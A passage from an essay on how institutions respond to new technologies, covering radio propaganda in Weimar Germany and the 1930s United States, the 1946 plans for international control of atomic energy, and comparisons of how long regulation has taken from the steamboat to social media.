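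Assuming four voters for each radio subscription, Adena and colleagues calculated that about 37 percent of listeners changed their behaviour in response to the message against extremist parties in 1930, and about 10 percent in response to the Nazi campaign of 1933. The Nazi campaign was shorter and aimed mainly at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio. It is also easier to put people off a party than to win their votes, since people who are put off can just stay at home.

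### Why the audience mattered

Later Nazi broadcasts had very different effects in different towns. Adena and colleagues measured popular antisemitism in the later 1930s by counting the Jews deported before 1942, mostly after other Germans denounced them, and readers' letters to the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*. On average, a signal one standard deviation stronger led to 21 percent more deportations and 22 percent more letters.

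The researchers then took the towns that had a Jewish community in the fourteenth century and compared those where townspeople had attacked it during the Black Death with those where they had not. An earlier study had found that these attacks predicted antisemitic violence under the Nazis. In towns with a medieval pogrom, radio's effect was between 2.6 and 3.8 times the average. In towns without one, a stronger signal led to 28 percent fewer deportations and 45 percent fewer letters. The researchers think that listeners who recognized the broadcasts as lies came to trust the regime less, and that some may have become more willing to hide Jews.

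An event almost six centuries earlier is a very indirect measure of local attitudes. The 1924 vote for an antisemitic party is a more direct measure, and it also shows that propaganda worked better on people who already agreed with it. The evidence that propaganda backfired is less certain because it depends mainly on the medieval measure.

### Hitler's speeches in person

Before 1933 Hitler reached voters mainly through rallies. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, collected records of 455 public appearances between March 1927 and March 1933, with a total attendance of at least 4.5 million. Hitler tended to visit populous places where the Nazis had a good chance of gaining a seat, so Selb and Munzert matched counties within 10 kilometres of a speech with similar counties farther away and compared how their votes changed from one election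 to the next.

Most estimates of how Hitler's speeches affected the vote were within one percentage point of zero, and larger crowds or repeated visits made no clear difference. The exception was the second round of the presidential election in April 1932, when the speeches won Hitler some votes, but far too few to change the result. Hindenburg had limited that campaign to six days and stayed at home, while Hitler used an aeroplane to make 21 appearances.

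This method compares visited counties with unvisited ones, so it would miss any effect Hitler's speeches had on the whole country at once. Selb and Munzert think such effects were small because the Nazis had little access to public media such as radio, the press was geographically fragmented, and the party's national paper had few readers. Their results still cast doubt on the idea that Hitler's oratory alone could win over the public. When radio helped the Nazis in 1933, they were already in government and had almost exclusive use of the stations.

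### Father Coughlin and Roosevelt

A broadcaster without government backing could also influence voters. Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit, began broadcasting sermons in 1926 and turned to politics after the Depression began. By the mid-1930s he had about 30 million weekly listeners. Coughlin first supported President Franklin D. Roosevelt, then turned against him and helped found a party to oppose him in 1936.

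Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, measured exposure to Coughlin's programme with the same kind of signal model. Terrain varies more in the United States than in Germany, so Wang could run a stricter test by comparing counties that would have had the same reception if the earth were smooth but differed because of hills between them and the transmitter. A signal one standard deviation stronger reduced Roosevelt's vote share by 2.4 percentage points. Most of those votes went to the Republicans, and the effect was larger in heavily Catholic counties. Stations that did not carry Coughlin had no such effect, so radio in general was not the cause.

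In the American Economic Association interview *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021), Wang estimates that Coughlin persuaded about 28 percent of his listeners to vote against Roosevelt, and adds that more literate counties were less affected. That is a high rate for any medium, but Roosevelt still won all but two states. Coughlin's later broadcasts were openly antisemitic, and cities with better reception of them were more likely to have a branch of the pro-Nazi German-American Bund.

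Radio also affected what governments did for voters. *Radio's Impact on Public Spending* (Strömberg, 2004) argues that politicians have more reason to help people who will hear about it. Under a major relief programme of the New Deal, Roosevelt's response to the Depression, counties with more radio listeners received more money, even after adjusting for poverty and unemployment. In regressions from a 1999 draft of the paper, relief per person was 6 to 11 percent higher for each additional 10 percentage points of households with a radio.

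Radio owners might have been better organized or more politically active in ways that the adjustments missed. But the result fits a prediction in Strömberg's companion paper, *Mass Media Competition, Political Competition, and Public Policy* (2004), that broadcasting should shift public spending towards poor and rural voters, whom newspapers had served less well. This effect is less conspicuous than a demagogue's influence, but it could continue for as long as people listened.

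Roosevelt explained his policies in radio talks known as Fireside Chats. Pedemonte (2020), in *Fireside Chats*, found that after the 1935 talk on new social programmes, spending on durable goods rose in cities with more exposure to it. An elected president could therefore use radio to make a recovery programme work better, in the same years that Hitler used it to help destroy German democracy.

### Did radio open the window?

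The Nazi share of the vote rose from 2.6 percent in 1928 to 37.3 percent in July 1932, while German radio was campaigning against the party. Goebbels was therefore wrong to credit radio with bringing the Nazis to power. The Depression had cost the moderate parties their majority in 1930, and governments then ruled by presidential decree, which made the end of German democracy possible. Hindenburg and Papen decided to make Hitler chancellor through private negotiations in which radio played no obvious part.

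Evidence from other countries also suggests that radio alone does not explain why democracies gave way to dictatorship. Italy's Fascists took power in October 1922, two years before regular broadcasting began there. Britain and the United States had more radios per person than Germany and remained democracies through the Depression.

Radio intensified conflicts that war and depression had already started. It may have slowed the Nazis in 1930, when they would otherwise have come close to the Social Democrats' 24.5 percent of the vote, and it helped them consolidate power in 1933. Its estimated effects are a few percentage points of the vote, which can matter a lot in a close election but are small compared with the effects of the Depression.

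### Control in a crisis

Adena and colleagues conclude that keeping extremists off the air can help protect a young democracy. Their results for 1930 support this, but the protection lasted only while the extremists' opponents were in office. Papen had also made the stations easier for the next chancellor to use by centralizing them in 1932. Rules about who may speak on air are a weak safeguard if an incoming government can immediately decide how to apply them.

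The BBC's governors had fixed terms, so a British prime minister could not ordinarily have replaced them all at once. But the government had emergency powers over the BBC, and it could often get what it wanted without using them. During the general strike of May 1926, when most newspapers could not print, Winston Churchill wanted the government to take over the company that then ran the BBC. The cabinet did not take it over, but the BBC broadcast the prime minister and kept the Labour leader off the air after the government objected.

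The American system made it hard for any one person to silence a speaker. When CBS dropped Coughlin in 1931, he bought time from individual stations. He lost his audience only after the broadcasters' trade association adopted a code in 1939 against discussing controversial issues in sponsored programmes, which left almost no station willing to sell him time. The system's openness protected Roosevelt's critics, but it also let Coughlin spread hatred of Jews for years.

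Private ownership would not have protected German radio for long, because the Nazis closed the independent newspapers within months. Private stations might have kept some opposition voices on the air until the March election. After that, an independent station would have depended for its survival on courts and police that the Nazis were also taking over.

Britain and the United States settled the organization of radio quickly. In Britain, broadcasting was licensed from the start and in wide use by 1923, and the BBC's charter settled its organization in 1927. Commercial stations eventually ended the BBC's monopoly, but no government has abolished the corporation. In the United States, broadcasting was in wide use by 1922. Congress first responded with the Radio Act of 1927 and settled the matter with the Communications Act of 1934, when it rejected a proposal to reserve a quarter of radio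 channels for non-profit stations.

Germany took much longer. Broadcasting came into wide use there in 1924, and the ban on political programmes followed two years later. After the Second World War, the Allied occupiers replaced the centralized Nazi system with regional public broadcasters, partly to keep any future government from controlling them all. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer later tried to set up a television company under federal control. In 1961, thirty-seven years after radio came into wide use, the Federal Constitutional Court stopped him, ruling that broadcasting belonged to the German states and had to be independent of the government.

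## Nuclear fission and the institutions of 1945 to 1957

Officials and scientists were discussing controls on nuclear weapons before the first bomb exploded, whereas governments began to regulate radio after the public had started using it. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in Berlin that a uranium atom can split when a neutron hits it, a process called fission. Each split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further atoms in a chain reaction. American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Within a year the United States had passed a law putting its nuclear programme under civilian control, where it remained. By then the United Nations was also debating whether an international authority should control the world's uranium, but no such authority was ever created.

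| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Discovery of fission |
| August 1945 | Bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| March 1946 | Acheson–Lilienthal report |
| June 1946 | Baruch Plan and Soviet counterproposal |
| August 1946 | US Atomic Energy Act |
| August 1949 | First Soviet nuclear test |
| December 1953 | President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech |
| August 1954 | Revised US Atomic Energy Act |
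| March 1957 | Treaty creating Euratom |
| July 1957 | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| August 1963 | Partial ban on nuclear tests |
| March 1970 | Non-Proliferation Treaty in force |

### The first proposals

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the idea of international control to 1944, when the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin D. Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and open talks. That September, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, warned that other countries could catch up within four years.

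Diplomacy moved quickly after Hiroshima. The United States, Britain and Canada called for a UN commission in November 1945, and the Soviet Union agreed in December. On 24 January 1946 the General Assembly created the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission without a dissenting vote. The commission could only make recommendations, and on security matters it answered to the Security Council, where each of the five great powers had a veto.

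### How the Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have worked

The State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson to prepare the American position, and the committee turned to five consultants. Their leader was David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company. Their main scientist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb.

Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, first looked for a way to make inspection work but concluded that it could not be the main safeguard. Making reactor fuel and making bomb material share many steps, so an inspector at a national plant would have to work out what its owners intended. A single uranium enrichment plant of the type then in use would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Good scientists would not want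 such dreary work, and inspectors who did no research of their own might not recognize a new way of making bomb material.

The consultants therefore proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations should do the dangerous work itself:

- It would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, and run the mines and refineries.
- It would own and run every plant that could make bomb material, and only the Authority could do research on nuclear explosives.
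- It would lease fuel to countries for research and power reactors. The fuel would be "denatured", or mixed with another form of the same element to make it hard to use in a bomb.
- It would spread its plants and stockpiles among several countries.

This arrangement would have made cheating much easier to recognize. If no country may mine uranium, any national uranium mine is a violation, and nobody has to prove what it is for. The consultants thought such a rule was practical because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction.

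The consultants proposed distributing the plants among countries in case the system broke down. The Authority could not defend a plant against the country it stood in, but if one country seized the plants on its territory, others would have similar plants on theirs. The plan could give other governments time to react if a country tried to build a bomb, though it could not prevent the attempt from succeeding. The consultants estimated that a country that diverted the fuel from a licensed power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons.

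Under the plan, the United States would have handed over its knowledge and plants in stages, with the details of bomb construction last. The plan did not specify when the country had to stop making bombs. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a well-equipped rival up to one year of a five-year programme.

Two of the plan's technical assumptions, about denaturing and the location of uranium, were weak. Within two weeks of the report's publication, a State Department press release, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), announced that a group of Manhattan Project scientists had met to re-examine denaturing. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, notes that 25 years later nobody had shown denaturing to work, and that uranium had turned up in places where no one expected it in 1946. Even with goodwill on all sides, governments would probably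 have had to redesign the system within a few years.

### What Baruch changed

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. He kept the Authority but made important changes, which he announced on 14 June 1946 in the speech now known as *The Baruch Plan* (1946).

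The largest change was Baruch's demand that the treaty fix penalties in advance and that no country be able to use its veto to protect a violator. The consultants had expected that a serious violation might lead to war, but left the response to governments. Baruch argued that a country might have a bomb within 12 months of seizing one of the Authority's plants, too soon for a long debate. He also replaced international ownership of mines with a vaguer "dominion" over uranium, after mining executives and his own advisers had objected.

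Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning nuclear weapons by treaty first and working out the details of control afterward.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | International ownership or lease | International "dominion", form left open | Not covered |
| Plants that make bomb material | International ownership | International management | Not covered |
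| Punishment | Left to governments | Fixed penalties, no veto | National laws, veto kept |
| American bombs | Given up at a stage to be negotiated | Given up once controls work | Destroyed within three months |

*The three main proposals of 1946.*

Baruch's plan also made a survey of uranium resources one of the first steps. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal where its uranium was while the United States still had its bombs and could walk away. Zaidi and Dafoe call this arrangement a "hidden U.S. veto". In the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, Barnard and colleagues had also wanted the Authority to start with raw materials, so a plan closer to theirs would have met much the same objection.

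### Why the talks failed

At the end of December 1946 the UN commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals, with ten votes in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to OSTI's *international control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, the Soviet Union objected that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. Its veto in the Security Council blocked the plan. The talks continued until November 1949, three months after the first Soviet test, but neither side changed its position much.

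One explanation is that Stalin would have built a bomb whatever the Americans offered. David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, dates Stalin's crash programme to August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, so Baruch's terms cannot have caused it. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. A late recollection is weak evidence by itself, and a country may start a weapons programme partly to have something to trade. But Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians generally think Stalin was unlikely to accept any form of international control. He did not seem to fear an arms race and believed he could catch up.

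Others blame the American terms. The veto took up much of the debate but had little practical importance. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and the commerce secretary Henry Wallace pointed out at the time that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Security Council decided. The Soviet Union also rejected international ownership as interference in its internal affairs, so dropping the demand about the veto would have left a major dispute.

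The order of the stages was a more serious obstacle, because each government was asking the other to give up its main protection first. Wallace complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that Baruch was asking to see both at once. Truman told Baruch in July 1946 not to "throw away our gun" until the rest of the world could not arm.

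The third explanation is that no workable inspection system existed. Inspectors who could find a hidden enrichment plant would also learn where the country's factories and airfields were. That information was dangerous to the Soviet Union while only its rival had nuclear bombs. But inspectors with less access could not have reassured the United States.

Gromyko said in July 1946 that inspection was incompatible with national sovereignty, but the Soviet position later softened. In October a scientific adviser told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that the position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Stalin's papers show that on 9 November he approved Molotov's proposal for special inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Holloway warns that this does not mean either man thought an agreement possible or desirable. In June 1947 the Soviet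 Union went further and proposed periodic inspection of nuclear plants under national ownership, the arrangement the American consultants had judged unsafe.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each probably enough to produce it. Stalin's determination is the best-supported explanation, and the veto is the weakest. More willing leaders might also have failed to solve the inspection problem, because it came from the unequal positions of the two countries. These judgments rest on one case, and historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

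The chance to create a central atomic authority had probably passed before the Soviet test of 1949, if it ever existed. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the Truman administration had given up whatever hope it had by mid-1946 and was negotiating mainly for propaganda. *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues instead that the 1949 test ended the chance. The Baruch Plan was also not a near miss in Capoccia and Kelemen's sense. Many Americans seriously considered international control, but there is little sign that the American and Soviet governments came close to agreeing on it.

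### Civilian control in the United States

Congress took less than a year to choose between two plans for running atomic energy. A bill of October 1945, which the army supported, would have given military officers a large role. Many of the scientists who had built the bomb lobbied against it, and in December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, created a full-time civilian commission whose members the president appointed with the Senate's consent. A military committee could advise the commission but not overrule it. The act also gave the government ownership of all fissionable material in the country.

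Civilian control came within a year of Hiroshima. Truman refused the armed forces custody of finished bombs in 1948, but they gradually obtained it during the 1950s. Civilian agencies have remained in charge of designing and producing the weapons. The government's monopoly on reactors ended in 1954, when the revised act let private companies own them under licence and made it easier to share nuclear technology with other countries.

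The domestic success may have made an international agreement harder. The 1946 act banned exchanging information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards were working. Wu suggests that foreign governments may have read such precautions as a sign that the United States meant to keep its monopoly. The fight over the bill also took up much of the time scientists might have spent on plans for international control.

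### Was 1957 a settlement?

By 1953 both superpowers had nuclear weapons, and proposals for control had become much more modest. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations that December, President Dwight Eisenhower suggested that governments give some of their fissionable material to an international agency, which would supply it for electricity, medicine and farming. He did not ask any country to give up its bombs in return. Soviet leaders were sceptical but joined the negotiations, where they supported India and other developing countries that opposed strict safeguards.

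The resulting agency, the IAEA, came into existence in July 1957. It could inspect projects it had supplied and others that governments placed under its supervision, but it had no power to stop a country from mining uranium or building a bomb.

Euratom was closer to the plan of 1946 in one respect, because its treaty made it the legal owner of the fissionable material in its members' civilian programmes, although members could use the material freely. Six western European countries signed the treaty in March 1957, and it took effect the following January. It exempted material for military use, which mattered to France, then working towards its own bomb.

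The first response to nuclear weapons was the UN commission, a public body that began work ten months after Hiroshima but had no power over any mine or plant. The IAEA, founded 12 years after the bombs, was the first worldwide body with such power. It did not settle the basic question of who could have nuclear weapons, which countries continued to dispute. France tested its first bomb in 1960 and China tested its first in 1964.

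The test ban of 1963 settled only part of the dispute. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect explosions from a distance. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how many inspections to allow on each other's territory, and inspection had also been an obstacle to the Baruch Plan seventeen years earlier.

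The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force from 1970, largely avoided the problem by requiring inspections mainly of countries that had not been part of the quarrel in 1946. It recognized the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China as nuclear powers. Every other member promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspections. The nuclear powers promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and negotiate towards disarmament, but they did not have to open their own plants to inspectors.

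The best date for a settlement on the spread of nuclear weapons is therefore 1970, 25 years after Hiroshima, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect. Its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, a generation later. Even 1970 is early, because France and China joined only in 1992, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty also did not settle how many weapons the great powers could have. The number of bombs had grown from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

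### What made a quick response possible

The army already owned the bomb factories, so Congress did not have to overcome resistance from private owners, as it had with steamboats and railroads. State ownership helped much less with international regulation, because the governments that had to agree to it were also the owners who stood to lose from it.

The danger was also obvious. Boiler explosions had killed a few thousand people over several decades, whereas two bombs destroyed two cities within three days. But public attention did not last indefinitely. By June 1946, The Spectator (1946) was already concerned about how to keep the public interested in the subject.

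Bomb material came from very few places. In 1945 the United States had the only large plants for making it and was secretly trying to buy up the world's best uranium. This concentration made it reasonable to imagine one authority controlling the whole supply, but it also gave the United States more to lose from sharing.

Finally, governments were already rebuilding international institutions after the war. The United Nations existed by then, so the General Assembly could create the atomic commission two weeks after its first session opened. Negotiators could also work from proposals drafted since 1944, much as lawmakers had built on earlier bills to write the steamboat and food laws.

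All four conditions were present at once, so the case cannot show which were necessary. They help explain why governments were quick to act at home and to open international talks, but they were not enough to produce an agreement.

### The bomb or the end of the war

Fifty countries signed the UN Charter on 26 June 1945, three weeks before the first nuclear test, so the bomb did not create the opportunity for new international organizations in general. Barnard and colleagues noted that the bomb appeared "at the very end of hostilities", when people were already thinking about how to prevent another war. Ambitious plans to control a dangerous technology could also arise without a nuclear bomb, as proposals for international control of aviation did between 1920 and 1945. Zaidi and Dafoe consider those proposals the next best comparison.

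The bomb still seems to have widened the options that governments would consider. In 1945 the United States insisted on a veto in the Security Council, partly because it would not let other countries order American troops into action. A year later it proposed to give up the veto over punishments for nuclear violations. Wu attributes the change mainly to the destructive power of the new weapon. The end of the war cannot easily explain it, since the United States had already been planning for the postwar period when it insisted on the veto. The United States risked little by making the offer if it expected the Soviet Union to refuse, but no other weapon led to such far-reaching proposals in the 1940s.

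The hydrogen bomb gives some idea of the political effect a new weapon could have when no world war had just ended. The first one the United States tested, in November 1952, was hundreds of times more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb, yet Eisenhower's proposal a year later was far more limited than the plans of 1946. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet Union now had its own bombs and Stalin's death in March 1953 had made talks easier. Still, it suggests that a more frightening weapon was not enough to revive the earlier plans.

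The end of the war was the main condition that made new international institutions possible, and the bomb prompted an attempt to bring atomic energy under international control. The outcome of that attempt depended mostly on the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. The bomb had a greater effect on institutions inside the United States. Peace would have ended many of the army's wartime powers anyway, but without a working bomb Congress would have had little reason to create a powerful atomic energy commission in 1946.

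## Whether institutions now settle faster after technical change

Comparisons that seem to show institutions adapting faster now, because technology moves faster, mix up three quantities: the time a technology takes to spread, the time to first response and the time to settlement. One such comparison sets the United States, which put its nuclear programme under civilian control within a year of Hiroshima, against Britain, which took 128 years after the spread of factory machinery to settle which men could vote.

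The time from invention to settlement can shrink even if institutions are no quicker than before. Suppose a technology takes 40 years to go from invention to wide use, and the conflicts it raises take another 30 years to settle. A later technology spreads in five years, and its conflicts also take 30 years to settle. The total time has halved, from 70 years to 35.

### The spread of technologies

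*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) estimates how long countries took to adopt 15 technologies after their invention. It infers each adoption date from the curve of a technology's use in a country, which rises steeply soon after the technology arrives and then flattens. By this method, the United States adopted steam and motor ships in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959.

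Countries adopted technologies an average of 47 years after their invention, and this lag shrank by 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented. Half of the countries took about a century to adopt railways but less than 15 years to adopt personal computers and the internet. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so digital technology did not start it.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo added mobile networks and renewable energy to the comparison in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* They found average lags of 51 years for the telephone, 49 for electricity, 28 for passenger aviation, 6 for the internet and 2 for fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks. Solar power took 56 years and electric cars took 37, so a recent invention does not always spread quickly. Existing infrastructure helps a technology spread. The chatbot ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within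 days of its release in 2022, according to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, because people could reach it over the internet.

Some of the acceleration may come from how researchers measure it. Comin and Hobijn's data end in 2003, so a technology invented in 1983 could not show a lag of more than 20 years. Fink and colleagues count everyone a 4G network covers, whether or not they use it. But these problems matter much less for nineteenth-century inventions, among which lags were already falling.

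A technology can also arrive in a country long before many people there use it. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) found that poor countries caught up with rich ones in how soon they adopted new technologies but fell further behind in how much they used them. On average, non-Western countries used a technology about half as intensively as Western ones. Fink and colleagues found that this gap has closed for recent mobile networks. New technologies reach most countries sooner than they used to, but the evidence that they come into heavy use sooner is weaker.

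### Rivalry between states

Politics also affects how fast technologies spread. A government can block a new technology to protect established firms, but falling behind may leave the country vulnerable to its rivals. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that this danger is greater when many states are similarly powerful, so governments should then do more to help new technologies spread.

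They tested this on twenty technologies in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. Their measure of how concentrated power is uses each state's share of the world's population, city dwellers, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel production, and energy use. If sᵢ is the average of state i's six shares and n is the number of states, the score is:

√[(Σsᵢ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

With four states, the score is 0 if all hold equal power, 0.58 if two of them hold half each, and 1 if one holds all the power.

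When the score fell by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, the use of new technologies grew by 5.6 percent a year instead of 4.26 percent. At the faster rate, use doubles in about 12 years instead of 16. Changes in concentration also tended to come before changes in adoption, as the theory predicts.

Milner and Solstad's main analysis has more than 80,000 observations, but every country has the same concentration score in a given year, and the score changes slowly. They therefore repeated the test with a single observation for each of 188 years and still found a clear relationship between concentration and adoption. However, the score rose most sharply after major wars, which also changed much else. Their result is good evidence that adoption comes in waves linked to world politics, and weaker evidence that concentration causes them.

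If they are right, adoption could slow again in a world with one or two dominant powers. Rivalry gives governments a reason to adopt a technology quickly, but it may also delay settlement by making them less willing to accept common limits on the technology, as the United States and the Soviet Union showed in 1946.

### Aviation, the internet and social media

Hundreds of pilots were flying in Europe by 1910, when governments met in Paris and failed to agree on how far a country could restrict foreign aircraft. The air raids of the First World War ended most support for letting foreign aircraft fly freely. Airlines began regular international flights in 1919, and that October governments signed the Paris Convention, which gave each state sovereignty over the air above its territory. The convention took effect in 1922.

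The United States never ratified the convention, and in 1928 it signed a separate one with other American countries. Fifty-two states signed the Chicago Convention in December 1944, and it replaced both agreements when it took effect in 1947. The Chicago Convention created the International Civil Aviation Organization, kept the rule on sovereignty, and left most routes and fares to agreements between pairs of governments. The arrangements for routes and fares have changed since, but the basic system has lasted.

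Congress passed the first major American law on the commercial internet, the Communications Decency Act, in February 1996, the year after the government ended the last restrictions on commercial traffic over the country's main network. The Supreme Court struck down the act's central limits on indecent material in 1997, but Section 230 survived. Under it, websites are generally not liable for what their users post. That rule is still disputed, and both Donald Trump and Joe Biden called for its repeal during the 2020 presidential campaign.

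Governments took longer to write rules specifically for social media. Several million Germans were using social networks by the end of 2007, but Germany's Network Enforcement Act took effect only in October 2017, when Facebook had two billion monthly users. The act required large networks to remove plainly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint. The European Union's Digital Services Act largely replaced it in 2024, but the American government has attacked the European rules as censorship. In December 2025, Australia banned children under 16 from holding accounts on major platforms, so even the question of who may use social media remains open.

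### Comparing the lags

| Conflict | Wide use | First response | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent armies in England (gunpowder) | 1450 | Not dated | 1689 (239 years) |
| Religion in the Holy Roman Empire (printing) | 1480 | 1485 (5) | 1648 (168) |
| Votes for British men (factory machinery) | 1790 | 1832 (42) | 1918 (128) |
| Hours in British textile mills | 1790 | 1802 (12) | 1853 (63) |
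| American steamboat boilers | 1817 | 1838 (21) | 1852 (35) |
| American railroad rates | 1830 | 1887 (57) | 1906 (76) |
| Telegrams between European countries | 1847 | 1849 (2) | 1865 (18) |
| Processed food shipped by American rail | 1880 | 1906 (26) | 1938 (58) |
| International civil aviation | 1919 | 1922 (3) | 1947 (28) |
| American radio | 1922 | 1927 (5) | 1934 (12) |
| British radio | 1923 | 1922 (0) | 1927 (4) |
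| German radio | 1924 | 1926 (2) | 1961 (37) |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | 1945 | 1946 (1) | 1970 (25) |
| Liability for posts on the American internet | 1995 | 1996 (1) | Open after 31 |
| Social media in Germany | 2007 | 2017 (10) | Open after 19 |

*Approximate dates, with years since first wide use in brackets. The stirrup is missing because historians cannot date its wide use or a settlement.*

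The median lag to a first response fell from 21 years for technologies that came into wide use before 1900 to two years for later ones. A likely reason is that twentieth-century governments already had ministries, regulators and international organizations that could take on a new subject. The British Post Office, for example, could license radio before most people had heard a broadcast.

The trend has exceptions. The archbishop of Mainz began censoring printed books within about five years, faster than Germany passed its law on social media. An early response can also accomplish little, as with Britain's factory law of 1802 and the United Nations commission of 1946.

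Settlement appears to have sped up too, with a median lag of about 70 years before 1900 and 25 years afterwards. The disputes over the internet and social media are unfinished, but including them would put the later median between 25 and 28 years, however long they last.

Differences in the type of conflict are a bigger problem for the comparison. The three longest lags come from struggles over religion, armies and the right to vote, while most of the later cases concern the regulation of an industry. Without those three, the earlier median falls to 58 years. International aviation and the telegraph are a closer match, because both needed common rules for traffic across borders, and aviation took ten years longer to settle. Radio reached Britain, the United States and Germany at almost the same time, yet its settlement lags range from 4 to 37 years. Differences between countries can therefore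 matter more than the period in which a technology arrived.

### How the choice of date changes the trend

The nuclear case could have three different settlement dates, depending on which conflict one has in mind.

| Settlement date | Conflict | Lag | Compared with American radio (12 years) | Median since 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Who runs the American programme | 1 year | Much shorter | 12 years |
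| 1957 | Whether a world body can inspect civilian projects | 12 years | The same | 12 years |
| 1970 | Which countries may have the bomb | 25 years | Twice as long | 25 years |

*How the nuclear settlement date affects the trend. The medians leave out unfinished cases.*

Someone comparing American radio with the bomb could therefore find that settlement became faster, became slower or stayed the same. The best settlement date for the spread of weapons is 1970, but 1946 is reasonable for the domestic question. A fair comparison would match the 1946 date with dates for other domestic questions, such as who should run American radio.

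The lag also depends on the choice of start and end dates. Counting aviation from 1910, when many private pilots were already flying, would lengthen its settlement lag from 28 years to 37. Considering only sovereignty over airspace could move the settlement date to 1922, three years after regular international flights began.

### Perez's recurring surges

A well-known theory holds that institutions catch up with technology at roughly regular intervals. In *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages*, the economist Carlota Perez (2012) divides economic history since 1771 into five surges, each beginning with a group of related technologies. For the first two or three decades, investors pour money into the new industries, inequality grows and a financial bubble forms. When it bursts, a recession puts pressure on governments to act. If they create suitable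 institutions, two or three decades of more widely shared growth follow.

Perez argues in *Technological revolutions, paradigm shifts and socio-institutional change* that institutions lag behind technical change because they fit the previous set of technologies. Their past success makes leaders slow to see that conditions have changed, and people who benefit from the old arrangements defend them. Her main example is the period after the crash of 1929, when many governments began to manage demand, recognize trade unions and provide social security. These policies helped create mass markets for the goods that factories could now produce.

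A new technology does not determine which institutions emerge. Perez points out that mass production supported Western democracies, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. In critical juncture terms, the crash is a trigger, and political choices decide the outcome.

Perez's own dates show no steady acceleration.

| Surge | Start | Turning point | Years from start to end of turning point |
|---|---|---|---|
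| Textile machinery and canals | 1771 | 1793–97 | 26 |
| Steam and railways | 1829 | 1848–50 | 21 |
| Steel and heavy engineering | 1875 | 1890–95 | 20 |
| Oil, cars and mass production | 1908 | 1929–43 (US) | 35 |
| Information technology | 1971 | 2007 onwards | Unfinished |

*Calculated from the dates in Perez's 2012 article.*

Perez's dating of the last turning point has also changed. According to the technology newsletter Stratechery, she first placed it at the dotcom crash around 2000 and later added the financial crisis of 2007–08. In 2019 she compared the present to the 1930s and said that the golden age had not yet come. By then the surge was 48 years old. If the theory allows a turning point to last until a golden age arrives, it is hard to see what evidence could refute the theory.

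In a largely admiring review of Perez's *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, published under the same title, Bertrand Roehner (2003) warns that five cases cannot support a theory with more than five adjustable parts. To get more cases, he suggests looking for smaller revolutions within single industries, such as the arrival of nylon or jet airliners.

Silverberg (2003), in *Long Waves*, is more sceptical. Economic records are too short to establish a cycle of about fifty years, and a researcher can produce almost any long cycle by choosing how to remove the growth trend. Statistical tests have found no convincing evidence of a fifty-year cycle. *Breaking the Waves* examined whether major innovations come in clusters and found support only for the weakest version of the idea, that the number of innovations varies more over time than it would if they arrived at random at a constant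 rate.

Silverberg also complains that theories like Perez's treat society as "a passive retarding factor" that eventually gives way to technology. This is partly unfair to Perez, who thinks governments can take a surge in very different directions. But the idea of lag does have a weakness here, because people may spend the delay arguing about what they want. A quick settlement may simply mean that one side was too weak to object.

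### Why the effects can take decades

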